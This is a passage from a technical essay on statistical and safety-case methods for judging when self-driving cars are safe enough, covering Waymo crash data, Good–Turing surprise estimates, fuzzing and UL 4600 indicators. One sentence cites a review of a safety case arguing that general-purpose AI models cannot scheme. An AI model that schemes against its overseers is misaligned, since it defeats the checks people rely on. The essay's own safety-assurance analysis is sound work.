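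Bishop and colleagues prefer the more modest question of how much longer the fleet can probably run without a mishap, given a period of safe operation. They call this way of expanding a fleet "bootstrapping" confidence. A few vehicles run safely for a while, which justifies running more of them for a limited time, and so on.

In the simplest version, the assessor states a probability that the driving system has no dangerous design fault at all. Say this is 90%, and the developer wants to operate for five times as long as it has so far. The worst case is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden but common enough to appear soon. Here that means a fault with about a 70% chance of staying hidden during the past period, and the probability of no mishap in the next one is

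(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7⁶) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.94

The table gives the initial confidence needed for a 95% probability of no mishap. The middle column converts the amount of operation into calendar time for a fleet that grows at a constant rate and so reaches that amount sooner.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Future calendar time, as a multiple of past time, for a growing fleet | Initial confidence needed |
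| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 82% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 92% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 93% |
| 100 | 9.1 | 95% |

In the bottom row, the initial confidence is almost as high as the confidence the developer wants, so the safe operation has added almost nothing to it. The top rows are more useful, because an assessor who thinks there is an even chance of a dangerous fault can still justify a further period of operation a fifth as long as the last.

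The method can also show when a fleet is growing too fast. In one example, five vehicles run safely for two years, and the manufacturer then adds ten a month. With 92% initial confidence, the period that is 95% likely to pass without a mishap drops to ten months. If the manufacturer adds only three a month for the first year, that period never falls below about 15 months.

These results best suit vehicles with simple tasks in controlled places, such as a truck in a mine. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to be very confident that a car using machine learning on public roads has no dangerous faults. For such a car, they start instead from a belief that the mishap rate is below some very small figure, which works for an early test period.

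A single mishap during testing destroys all the confidence built up by the mileage before it. A car with an acceptable rate of one mishap per 100 million km still has about a 10% chance of having one in its first 10 million km. If it does, the developer cannot easily tell whether the mishap was bad luck or the car's true rate is too high.

### Ten ways to reduce the driving

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to shorten road tests. The first is the breakdown of harm described above, and several others appear in ISO 21448.

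| Approach | How it could save driving | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break down the acceptance criterion | Count false braking instead of injuries | The factors may depend on each other |
| Break down the hazardous behaviour | Count false collision warnings inside the software, which are more common than false braking | The share that leads to braking may differ between systems |
| Use redundancy | Give each of several independent channels an easier target | The channels may share weaknesses |
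| Lower the confidence level | Accept a larger chance of passing a bad car | Hard to justify |
| Test sequentially | Check the results continuously and stop when they are clear | Beating the event-free distance at 99% confidence means failing most good cars |
| Use Bayesian statistics | Take credit for experience with earlier cars | No standard way to turn experience into a starting belief |
| Drive difficult routes | Go where failures are likely, then correct for it | No published example of the correction for road tests |
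| Analyse extreme values | Estimate the rate of failures from near misses | Results depend on how the team measures a near miss |
| Replay old recordings | Run new software on data from past drives | New sensors would have recorded something different |
| Test scenarios | Replace distance with selected situations | No agreed threshold for sufficient coverage |

They conclude that all ten have missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and that nothing they found can fully replace road testing. They describe their ratings as subjective. But Continental, a car supplier, funded the work and some of its employees took part, so any bias would presumably have favored finding that less road testing is needed.

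Several of these approaches also give up some of the protection against unlisted causes. Scenario tests include only the situations somebody selected. Near misses can reveal an unlisted cause, but only if it produces near misses before it produces a crash. Near-miss data will show that a car usually stops too close to pedestrians, but may not show that it fails to see one rare kind of pedestrian if it sees all the others perfectly. Lowering the confidence level keeps every cause in the count, but the resulting limit is weaker.

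### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven enough to test some of these ideas. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five US metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are approximate, calculated from the crash reductions Waymo published.

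| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

Waymo's record is strong evidence even for serious injuries. With three serious crashes, the Poisson calculation gives a 95% upper limit of one per 35 million miles, while the human benchmark is one per 4.7 million. The count includes crashes from unlisted causes, so failures that Waymo's engineers did not anticipate did not produce many serious crashes on these roads during this period.

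The data do not support a similar conclusion about deaths. Waymo includes them in the most severe category but does not report them separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure is for a system that stays unchanged, has no fatalities, and is compared with the national average.

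The comparison also covers only surface streets, not freeways, in cities that get little snow. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, even if the vehicle may have contributed, because police data on human drivers omit vehicles that weren't touched.

Results also vary by type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections are 96% below the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below it. A developer may therefore see different problems to fix when looking at each type than when looking at the total.

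An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller advantage. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Waymo's own injury figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction of any city, at 90%. The institute's overall crash rate for Waymo is nearly twice Waymo's injury crash rate, so the institute probably counted many minor crashes. Both analyses favour Waymo, but the size of the benefit depends on the outcome measured and the benchmark used.

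Software changes make the record harder to use. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases, so the result is an average weighted towards recent versions. If one release drove 5 million miles and was no safer than human drivers, it would cause about one serious crash on average, which would be hard to notice in a total of three over 271 million miles.

Chambers, a systems engineer, takes the strictest view, that every change to a line of code or a neural network parameter invalidates safety claims based on operating hours. Chambers is right about the formula, which describes one fixed system, but goes too far in discounting the earlier evidence, because a long run of releases with few serious crashes is some reason to trust the process that produced them. Bishop and colleagues take a middle position. If the developer can show that a change did not make the car less safe, the old miles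 still count and even give a pessimistic estimate of its safety, though this is hard to show for a large machine-learning system.

A big fleet can also gather new evidence quickly. Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it could show with 95% confidence that a single release beats the human benchmark for serious injuries if the release drove about 14 million miles, or three and a half weeks, without a serious crash. For fatalities, Waymo would have to leave the software unchanged for about 16 months to drive the 275 million miles.

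Crash evidence from driverless miles arrives after the release. Waymo describes its crash record as a retrospective check, and decides whether each release is ready by other means. When it started, it had too few driverless miles to do otherwise. In October 2020, Waymo (2020) reported 74,000 driverless miles, along with more than 20 million miles of automated driving in total, nearly all with a trained operator on board. Even with no events, 74,000 miles could only have shown an event rate below one per 25,000 miles, while human drivers on Waymo's current benchmark have one injury crash per 265,000 miles. Waymo based its decision to run cars without drivers on hazard analysis, simulation, supervised driving and engineering judgement.

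## Estimating how many surprises remain

Test driving that is too short to set an upper limit on serious harm can still provide evidence about what the team has not yet found. A lot probably remains if every week turns up something new, but if months pass with nothing new, the next discovery is probably some way off.

This kind of evidence counts situations the team had not anticipated, whether or not they caused harm. For example, if a car meets a street parade missing from its specification and stops safely, nobody is hurt, but the team has found a gap. Braking for a drinks can adds to the count of false braking, but reveals nothing new if the engineers already knew about the problem. Gaps usually turn up much more often than injuries, so a team can measure their rate with far less driving. To estimate risk from that rate, the team also needs to know what share of the gaps would lead to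 harm.

### The surprise arrival rate

In *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), Koopman proposes tracking the *surprise arrival rate*, or how often surprises occur during testing. A *surprise* is an event showing that the requirements or the description of the environment missed something. Code that doesn't meet its specification is an ordinary bug and doesn't count. Many disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over or the system gives up, don't count either, so the team has to investigate each one and count only those that reveal a gap.

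If surprises occur every hour in testing, they will probably occur about every hour in early deployment. Hourly surprises after release are unlikely if testing has run for 100,000 hours without one.

The idea comes from *software reliability growth modelling*, which engineers have used for more than 40 years to decide when to ship a program. They test the program, fix the bugs they find, fit a curve to the weekly bug counts and extrapolate it. The estimate depends heavily on the curve they choose. Suppose a team finds 80 bugs in the first week and 40 in the second. At least two curves fit those counts exactly. If the count halves every week, about 40 bugs remain. If it is proportional to one over the week number, the team will find about 114 more by week ten and still not be finished.

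### The Good–Turing estimate

A plain count of surprises ignores how often each type has occurred. Types that have occurred only once are particularly informative, because a test that turns up many of them has probably missed other rare types. According to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), the statistician Ronald Fisher and two colleagues used this idea to study the unseen part of an animal population.

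Alan Turing developed the standard estimate while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953:

chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / all observations

Suppose a team logs 400 surprises, including repeats, and 60 of them are of types that occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new type is 60/400, or 15%. The estimate treats each logged surprise in turn as if it were the next one and checks whether its type appears among the other 399. For 60 of the 400, it does not.

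The estimate is fairly precise if the surprises are independent and the mix of types is stable. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is less than one divided by the number of observations. With 400 surprises, the typical error is therefore less than five percentage points.

If the 400 surprises came from a million km of driving, unseen types cause about 60 surprises per million km. That rate should remain after engineers fix every type they have seen, if the fixes work and break nothing else. ISO 21448, as quoted by Birkemeyer and colleagues, addresses a similar quantity, the "likelihood of encountering an unknown scenario leading to hazardous behaviour". The Good–Turing figure is broader because it includes harmless surprises.

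*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) distinguishes the number of unseen types from their combined probability. A common estimate of the number, due to the statistician Anne Chao, squares the number of types seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. With 60 types seen once and 20 seen twice, this gives 3,600/40, or 90 unseen types. As with unlisted hazards generally, the number is a poor guide to the risk, so the combined probability is more useful for a safety decision.

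### Residual risk in fuzzing

Software testers use these estimates in *fuzzing*, in which a program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs and runs another program on them to see whether it crashes. Böhme treats each distinct path through the tested program's code as a species and each input as a captured animal. In one example, a fuzzer called AFL tested a library for handling JPEG images:

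| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |

Discoveries had become about nine times rarer, but a tester who looked only at the time since the last new path would conclude that they had sped up. Böhme found that this waiting time often changes by orders of magnitude within a minute.

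Böhme uses the chance of a new path as an upper limit on the *residual risk*, here meaning the chance that the next input exposes an undiscovered bug. If no input has crashed the program so far, any input that does must be of a type the fuzzer has not yet seen, so a crash cannot be more likely than a new type.

This is a loose limit. If the inputs were independent draws from a fixed distribution, the zero-event formula would put the crash rate after 12 hours below 1 in 21 million with 95% confidence, a limit about 150 times lower. So when those conditions hold and testers can count the harm directly, the discovery estimate adds little. It is more useful for deciding whether further searching is worthwhile.

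Estimates of the number of unseen paths did worse in this example. At 12 hours, Chao's formula gives about 1,430 undiscovered paths, but AFL found roughly 450 more by the end of the week, so the estimate was about three times too high. At 24 hours, the formula gives 107, but AFL found roughly 300 more by the end of the week, so the estimate was about three times too low.

AFL also breaks one of the assumptions, because it keeps and mutates inputs that reached new code, which changes the chance of finding each remaining path. Böhme's experiments suggested that the resulting bias shrinks over time. However, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the usual estimators substantially understate the risk for fuzzers of this kind. A tester who trusts them may stop a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the permitted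 risk. A team that keeps sending test cars back to places where surprises occurred has a similar problem.

The estimate can also be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, consider an imaginary program whose hundredth run enters a new region and touches about a thousand new pieces of code. The number of pieces seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 runs gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. They instead count the *runs* that contain at least one such piece, which gives 3 out of 100. On real programs, this correction cut the median error to a fifth of its original size. Similarly, a car's drive through a carnival might produce 30 new types, and the same correction would count it as one drive.

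### The heavy tail

Testing can improve two cars by very different amounts even if they start with the same rate of hazardous events. Suppose each car has one hazardous event per 10,000 hours, each car's causes are equally common, and engineers fix each cause perfectly the first time it appears.

| | Car with 10 causes | Car with 10,000 causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often each cause produces an event | Once in 100,000 hours | Once in 100 million hours |
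| Effect of fixing causes | Fixing 9 removes 90% of the risk | Fixing 100 removes 1% of the risk |
| Average time between events after those fixes | 100,000 hours | 10,101 hours |
| Average testing needed to remove 90% of the risk | 190,000 hours | 230 million hours |

Koopman (2018) made this argument in *Software Risk and Autonomy* using examples with 100 and 100,000 causes of unsafe surprises. With 100,000 causes, a billion miles of testing and fixing raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

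Before any fixes, the two cars in the table have the same surprise arrival rate but different Good–Turing estimates. Suppose the team logs 100 events on each car without changing the software, which takes about a million hours per car. With 10 causes, each appears about ten times and almost none appears only once, so the estimate is close to zero. With 10,000 causes, nearly every event has a cause that appears only once, so the estimate is about 99%. In the second case, the developer can therefore find out that fixing the causes seen so far will achieve very little.

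Real cars probably have a few common causes of surprises and many rare ones. Early fixes remove the common causes, so the surprise rate drops quickly at first. Once mostly rare causes are left, the rate almost stops falling. A reliability growth curve fitted to the early drop would predict far too few remaining surprises.

How heavy the tail is on public roads is uncertain. Koopman's 2018 slide on it puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

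### What counts as a type

The Good–Turing estimate depends on how analysts group events. If they regroup 40 of the 60 one-off surprises as 20 pairs of similar events, only 20 one-offs remain and the estimate falls from 15% to 5%, even though the car has not changed.

A fuzzer can identify a path automatically, but road traffic has no natural equivalent of a path. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) estimates how many recorded scenarios a team needs before it can treat its list of scenario types as complete. The simulations added an imaginary type that makes up one in 1,000 scenarios, then drew scenarios at random until every type had appeared. With 15 known types, about 3,000 draws were enough in 95% of simulations. The zero-event formula gives almost the same number, because the imaginary type is by far the rarest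 and nearly always the last to appear. *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios* (Celin, 2019) instead applies estimators from biology, including Chao's, to a Dutch database of real traffic. These estimators don't require an assumption about how common an undiscovered type is.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, ran Hauer's test on German motorway recordings that a neural network had sorted into categories. The test required 3,853 samples with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128, and 35,773 with 253. Their training set had 9,841, so it was complete with 64 categories but not with 128 or 253, and they had no reliable rule for choosing the number of categories. The network also assigned every recording to the most similar category and used only the positions and speeds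 of up to nine vehicles, so low sun or a pedestrian in the road could never have appeared as a new category.

Finer categories generally make coverage look worse. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) estimate how much of real use falls on situations with too few examples in the data. In a dataset from wearable motion sensors, they split 14 activities into 78 states by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. When they split the activities more finely still, about 95% of use fell on states with fewer than five examples.

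A reasonable rule for cars would be to treat two surprises as the same type if one fix would handle both. The team should write the rule down before the test, because when a release date is close, it is easy to find similarities between surprises that each occurred only once.

### Other ways to get a falsely low estimate

The surprise arrival rate falls if testers stop looking. Koopman stresses that teams have to investigate near misses and odd behaviour that did no harm. The Good–Turing estimate depends on one-offs, which are especially easy to dismiss as glitches. If the team in the earlier example discards 40 of its 60 one-offs, the estimate becomes 20/360, or under 6%.

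Careful testing can also miss failures that lie outside the space being searched. Böhme compares a fuzzer that cannot generate certain inputs to a net that misses species smaller than its mesh. Simulated driving has the same limitation if the simulator contains no wet concrete or downed power lines.

Fixes change the system, so counts logged before a fix are not a reliable guide to the new version. A fix may also fail. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* cites a report that a school district tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, without success.

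The environment also changes, and some surprises can affect many cars in a fleet at once. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives Halloween costumes, blizzards and clock changes as examples. A driving log that ends in September may have a low surprise rate and still be a poor guide to how many surprises will occur on Halloween.

Severity is the hardest problem. Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots, which would almost certainly be missing from a sample of a million tickets. An unseen type that kills people and occurs once in 100 million km would have had a 1% chance of appearing in the million km of driving in the earlier example. It would make up only one in 6,000 of the surprises expected from unseen types, so the 15% estimate would be practically the same without it. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each situation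 by its consequences, but nobody can assign a weight to a situation they have not thought of.

### When a flat curve is a reason to stop

A graph of distinct types found against hours of testing flattens as discoveries become rare, which is a good reason to stop repeating the same search. Lee and Böhme suggest switching to a new campaign with different starting inputs, or to another technique. A team testing cars might move from summer motorways to city streets in winter. If new types then appear quickly, the curve had flattened because of the routes the team was driving.

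A flat curve can also support a limited numerical claim. If no new type of failure appears in 300,000 km of fresh, representative driving with the release software, the zero-event formula gives a 95% upper limit of one surprise per 100,000 km from types not yet seen.

A test that finds no surprises does not show that the list is complete or that the remaining surprises are tolerable in a large fleet. Suppose unseen causes together produce one surprise per million hours. A test of 100,000 hours would have about a 90% chance of finding none, yet 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day would encounter one every ten days on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the cars respond. Koopman therefore wants a developer to have both a low surprise arrival rate before deployment and a good record of the car recognising that something has gone wrong and responding safely.

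## UL 4600: a safety case that field data can refute

A developer who releases a car before all its possible failures are known needs a way to tell when an unexpected failure proves the safety argument wrong. Under UL 4600, developers tie claims in the safety case to measurements and keep taking those measurements for as long as the vehicle is in use.

### What the standard prescribes

Under UL 4600, an assessor judges the developer's safety case, and the standard does not mandate a design process. The first edition, Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a hazard log but accepts any reasonable way of finding hazards. "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it," said Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

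According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard also does not set an acceptable level of risk. Koopman and Widen point out that whoever writes the safety case defines what "safe" means in it. One developer could aim for one death per 100 million miles and another for one per billion, and both could conform, so someone else has to decide whether either figure is good enough.

UL 4600 does prescribe a long list of topics. Each clause contains a requirement followed by *prompt elements*, which are points for the safety case to address. They come in four main grades: mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended. The prompts can remind a team of hazards that other people have thought of, but this list is also incomplete. UL (2023) calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptably complete safety case and expects design teams to add their own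 items.

A developer can exclude a difficult prompt from the operational design domain, but must then argue that the exclusion itself is safe. In one of UL's examples, a developer excludes snow, but the safety case must still cover unforecast snow that starts during a trip. The developer argues that the car can stop in its lane, and presents evidence that such snow is rare enough locally for the occasional stop to be an acceptable risk. Excluding unpaved roads creates a similar obligation, because a paved road may lose its markings for a few days during resurfacing.

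Koopman, a principal contributor to UL 4600, explains the assessment in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. When he and Widen prefer UL 4600 to ISO 21448, he is therefore judging a standard he helped develop. Experts in the development team do the substantive technical assessment. An independent assessor, who may work for the same company, mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The assessor's report states how far the developer has met the standard but does not reveal what is in the safety case, so the public cannot check the argument.

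UL revised several requirements in the second edition (March 2022), including those on hazards, sensors and object tracking. The third edition added examples for self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

### A claim about pedestrians, step by step

A safety performance indicator (SPI) has a metric, a threshold and a claim in the safety case that depends on whether the metric meets the threshold. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* uses this test to exclude measurements such as how smoothly a car corners, which may matter to passengers but need not support any safety claim. The percentage of objects a camera misses, say 1%, is also not an SPI until someone works out how good the camera has to be when combined with the other sensors.

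Perception is an obvious place to use indicators. The 2019 draft of UL 4600 required at least a false negative rate and a false positive rate to support a claim that perception works acceptably, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). The example below uses false negatives, meaning pedestrians the system misses, and all its figures are invented.

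| Step | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The front camera misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians within 40 m, and the lidar (a laser scanner) covers for those misses |
| Metric | Pedestrians per week that the lidar tracked and the camera missed |
| Threshold | More than 18 misses in a week, in which the fleet passes about 10,000 pedestrians |
| Breach | The count is about six a week in summer, then reaches 27 in one week in October |
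| Root cause | In 25 of the 27 cases, low sun was shining into the camera |
| Change | Restrict the service, fix the camera and correct the safety case |

In both summer and October, the camera misses one in ten pedestrians when the sun is low. In summer the fleet passes only about 40 people a week in such light. In October the sun is low during the evening rush, and the number rises to 250.

The claim allows only ten misses a week, but the threshold is 18 because the count varies by chance. A camera exactly at the permitted rate would have more than ten misses in 42% of weeks, and a team that investigated each of those weeks would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. The same camera would have more than 18 misses in fewer than 1% of weeks. However, the higher threshold slows detection. If the true rate doubles, the count passes 18 in only 62% of weeks, whereas it would pass ten in 99%.

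If the safety case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million km, a single incident in the first 10 million km may be bad luck, so it is a reason to investigate. A second incident within that distance is a strong reason to withdraw the claim, because the chance of two or more would be only 0.5% if the claim were true.

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, divide the changes a team can make after the root-cause analysis into changes to the operation, the system and the safety framework. Here, the operator could keep cars off west-facing streets before sunset, which takes effect within hours. Engineers could retrain the detector or fit a sunshade, which takes longer. The safety team should add low sun to the hazard log. It should also replace the claim with separate ones for low sun and other light, each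 with its own indicator, because a single overall count would look acceptable again the following summer.

The count went up even though nobody had listed low sun as a hazard. This kind of indicator responds to any cause, listed or not, that makes the camera miss people the lidar detects. But it doesn't count pedestrians whom both sensors miss, so the team needs another way to find these cases, such as having people review a random sample of recordings.

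### Leading and lagging indicators

Camera misses are a *leading* indicator, because they can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. Collisions and injuries are *lagging* indicators, which record harm that has already happened. Chapter 16 of UL 4600 covers both, and Ratiu and colleagues set out its main duties:

- Clause 16.1.1 makes the indicators part of the safety case.
- Clauses 16.2.1 to 16.2.5 govern how the developer defines them. A note to 16.2.2 rules out relying on lagging indicators alone.
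- Clause 16.3.1 covers collecting breaches and the underlying data.
- Clause 16.3.2 covers using the results to improve the vehicle.
- Clause 16.3.3 covers using other data to check and improve how well the indicators predict trouble.

The last duty matters because a leading indicator is useful only if it predicts harm. If camera misses halve but pedestrian injuries stay the same, the number of misses was probably a poor guide to the risk. A prompt in the risk assessment chapter highly recommends that developers make this comparison and recalibrate the leading metrics against actual outcomes.

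For software updates, other clauses require developers to record which configuration each measurement came from and to consider whether an update needs different indicators. This avoids some of the confusion caused by mileage totals that mix several releases.

A developer can also turn the surprise arrival rate into an indicator by giving it a threshold and a claim, such as "the team finds a new gap in the requirements less than once per 100,000 km". This indicator would catch some problems that don't affect any of the measured components.

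### What a record without breaches is worth

UL 4600 defines a breach to mean that the claim is false, but a claim can also be false while its indicator stays within the threshold. The invented fleet had this problem all summer. Its safety case required the camera to work in low sun. The camera failed to do so, but the weekly count never came near 18.

A measure that Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend for weighing evidence helps to show how much a clean record is worth. For a claim c and evidence e, it is

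weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

The result is near 1 if the evidence is likely only when the claim is true, and near 0 if it is about equally likely either way.

A week without a breach has a probability of 99% if the camera misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians and 38% if it misses 1 in 500, which gives it a weight of 0.45 as evidence against the higher rate. Four such weeks raise the weight to 0.96, so the record is quite good evidence that the overall miss rate has not doubled.

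The same weeks provide almost no evidence about low sun. In summer, the team would expect two misses a week if the camera coped with low sun and six if it did not, and a count above 18 is unlikely either way, so the weight stays practically zero however many summer weeks the team adds. Someone who read the individual reports could still have found the problem, since about four of the six weekly misses happened in low sun. It is therefore worth some of the team's time to investigate misses even when the count is below the threshold.

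Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, build the asymmetry into a numerical safety case. Their example is a system that detects traffic cones, which had found 2,334 cones and missed 106 in earlier tests. In a driving simulator, a monitor looks at ten frames at a time. A frame counts against the system if it misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. With r good frames and s bad ones, the monitor assigns

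belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. If two of the ten are bad, belief falls to 0.67 and disbelief rises to 0.17. The method then combines this result with the existing confidence in the claim and applies an extra penalty for bad frames. Adding these ten frames to the earlier test counts instead would lower the success rate from 95.66% to 95.59%, a change too small to notice. With the penalty, confidence drops at once and recovers slowly.

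The method still treats uneventful driving as stronger evidence than it is. In the published pseudocode, a frame with no cones in range counts as a good frame, so driving along an empty road increases confidence in cone detection. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, although neighbouring frames show much the same scene. Herd and colleagues plan to relax that assumption. A developer using their method on real roads would need to count only frames that contain cones, and would also need a substitute for the exact cone positions that the simulator provides.

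### Challenges to the indicators themselves

The claim that indicators keep a safety case valid rests on a safety argument of its own, which can be wrong. Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom work for Volkswagen companies, wrote this argument out and looked for weaknesses in it. Its top claim is that the developer uses the indicators to keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. Three claims support it: the indicators cover the safety case well enough, the developer collects and analyses breaches in time, and the response is adequate.

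They found 11 challenges and proposed eight second-level indicators, or *meta-SPIs*, to detect when a challenge has come true. These are the main ones:

| Challenge | Warning sign |
| --- | --- |
| No set of indicators covers a complex system in an open world | A loss occurs, but no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold |
| Leading indicators predict too little | A high-level claim fails with no breach further down |
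| Analysis leaves too little time to act | An indicator breaches again before the team has finished analysing the last breach |
| The team cannot find the cause | An investigation ends without a conclusive answer |
| The response comes too late or does not work | The same indicator breaches again after the response |
| Restricting the service is not enough | Breaches continue under the restriction |

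Some of these signs require immediate action. If breaches arrive faster than the team can analyse them, Ratiu and colleagues recommend contingency measures straight away. If breaches continue while a restriction is in place, the operator should tighten it and may have to ground the fleet.

The coverage challenge is the hardest to answer. Its warning sign appears only after a loss, so it is a lagging indicator of whether the leading indicators work. That may be tolerable if the loss is a dented bumper, but not if it is a crash that kills several people. The time available also shrinks as the fleet grows. (Updating the hazard log after deployment, with real cases of late correction, is a subject of its own.)

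Ratiu and colleagues challenge only the claims they consider more uncertain. They do not challenge the claim that the mechanism for collecting breaches is dependable, though it deserves some suspicion. If a software update stops half the cars from reporting camera misses, the weekly count falls and the camera appears to have improved. The team can guard against this by also tracking how many pedestrians the fleet reports passing, since a sudden drop from 10,000 to 5,000 would reveal the fault.

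The proposal is theoretical and includes no results from a fleet. Ratiu and colleagues say their set of second-level indicators is incomplete, and they plan to validate it.

### Doubts that no indicator settles

Some doubts concern things a car cannot count, such as whether lidar is a reliable way to check what the camera missed. Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute, developed Assurance 2.0, a method that deals with such doubts mostly by reasoning. They call a reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument a *defeater*. A defeater may show that the evidence is too weak or irrelevant, or it may be evidence that the claim is false.

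In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an analyst who claims that a system is reliable, based on a report that it passed N tests. A critic objects that an unreliable system would also pass N tests eventually if failures along the way didn't matter, so the analyst changes the claim to N successive passes with no other failures. The next doubt is about the *oracle*, the procedure that judges whether each test result is correct. Engineers had validated it on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed a little. Without more information about the changes, Bloomfield and Rushby give that validation no weight.

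A team can resolve a defeater by showing that it is mistaken, or by changing the system or the argument so that it no longer applies. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls a case *indefeasible* if the team has considered all credible doubts so thoroughly that it is confident no remaining doubt could change the decision. The search for defeaters can stop at that point. Doubts may remain if the team has identified, examined and consciously accepted them.

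In the pedestrian example, someone might worry that a person carrying a large mirror could confuse both the camera and the lidar. The team has no data on how often this happens. After testing that the car slows for mirrors, the team might accept the doubt because the car slows for any object it cannot classify. It should record that reason and what would reopen the question, such as one report of a car failing to slow. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for this, with fields for the rationale, assumptions and potential impact, so reviewers can audit a dismissed doubt and reassess it when conditions change. For general-purpose AI models, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) similarly recommends stating what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

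Small doubts about individual claims can add up. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence in each supporting claim when the argument is deductive and the claims are independent, so twenty claims held with 99% confidence give only 82% confidence in the conclusion. They mostly prefer qualitative judgements to such calculations, and cite a study by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway that got implausible results from all 12 of the methods it examined for calculating confidence in a safety case. Some of the 12 are in the same family as Herd and colleagues' method.

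Assurance 2.0 also reintroduces the completeness claim. When an argument goes through the hazards one by one, Bloomfield and Rushby require a supporting claim that the team has identified all of them and considered them singly and in combination. They suggest that evidence of a diligent, well-accepted hazard analysis might be enough. That is doubtful for a car on public roads, because FMEA and STPA each missed hazards in a much simpler braking system.

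Their 2020 paper sets an even stricter standard, under which a safety case is not indefeasible if there may be doubts that nobody knows about. Probably no self-driving car has a safety case that meets that standard. The 2024 paper mainly addresses conventional systems such as flight controls, for which it expects near-complete understanding of how the system works and what its hazards are.

Bloomfield and Rushby also use a technique that suits open environments better. In one example, they identify two sources of doubt but are not sure that these are the only ones, so they add a third claim, called "other doubts", with no evidence behind it. A car developer could keep such an entry in the safety case permanently and support it with test mileage, a low rate of surprises and the safety performance indicators. The developer would then be claiming that whatever is missing from the list adds little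 risk, rather than that the list is complete.

### The objection from confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, has criticised safety cases because people who set out to show that a system is safe may favour evidence that it is. This is a serious objection to UL 4600 because the developer writes the argument, defines acceptable risk and provides the experts for the technical assessment.

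One reply is that the hazard analysis comes before the argument that the system is safe. According to *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017), analysts using FMEA or STPA are trying to show that hazards exist, so a safety case built on their results is less biased. But this reduces bias in the list of hazards more than in the later claims that each hazard is under control, which a developer close to a release date most wants to believe.

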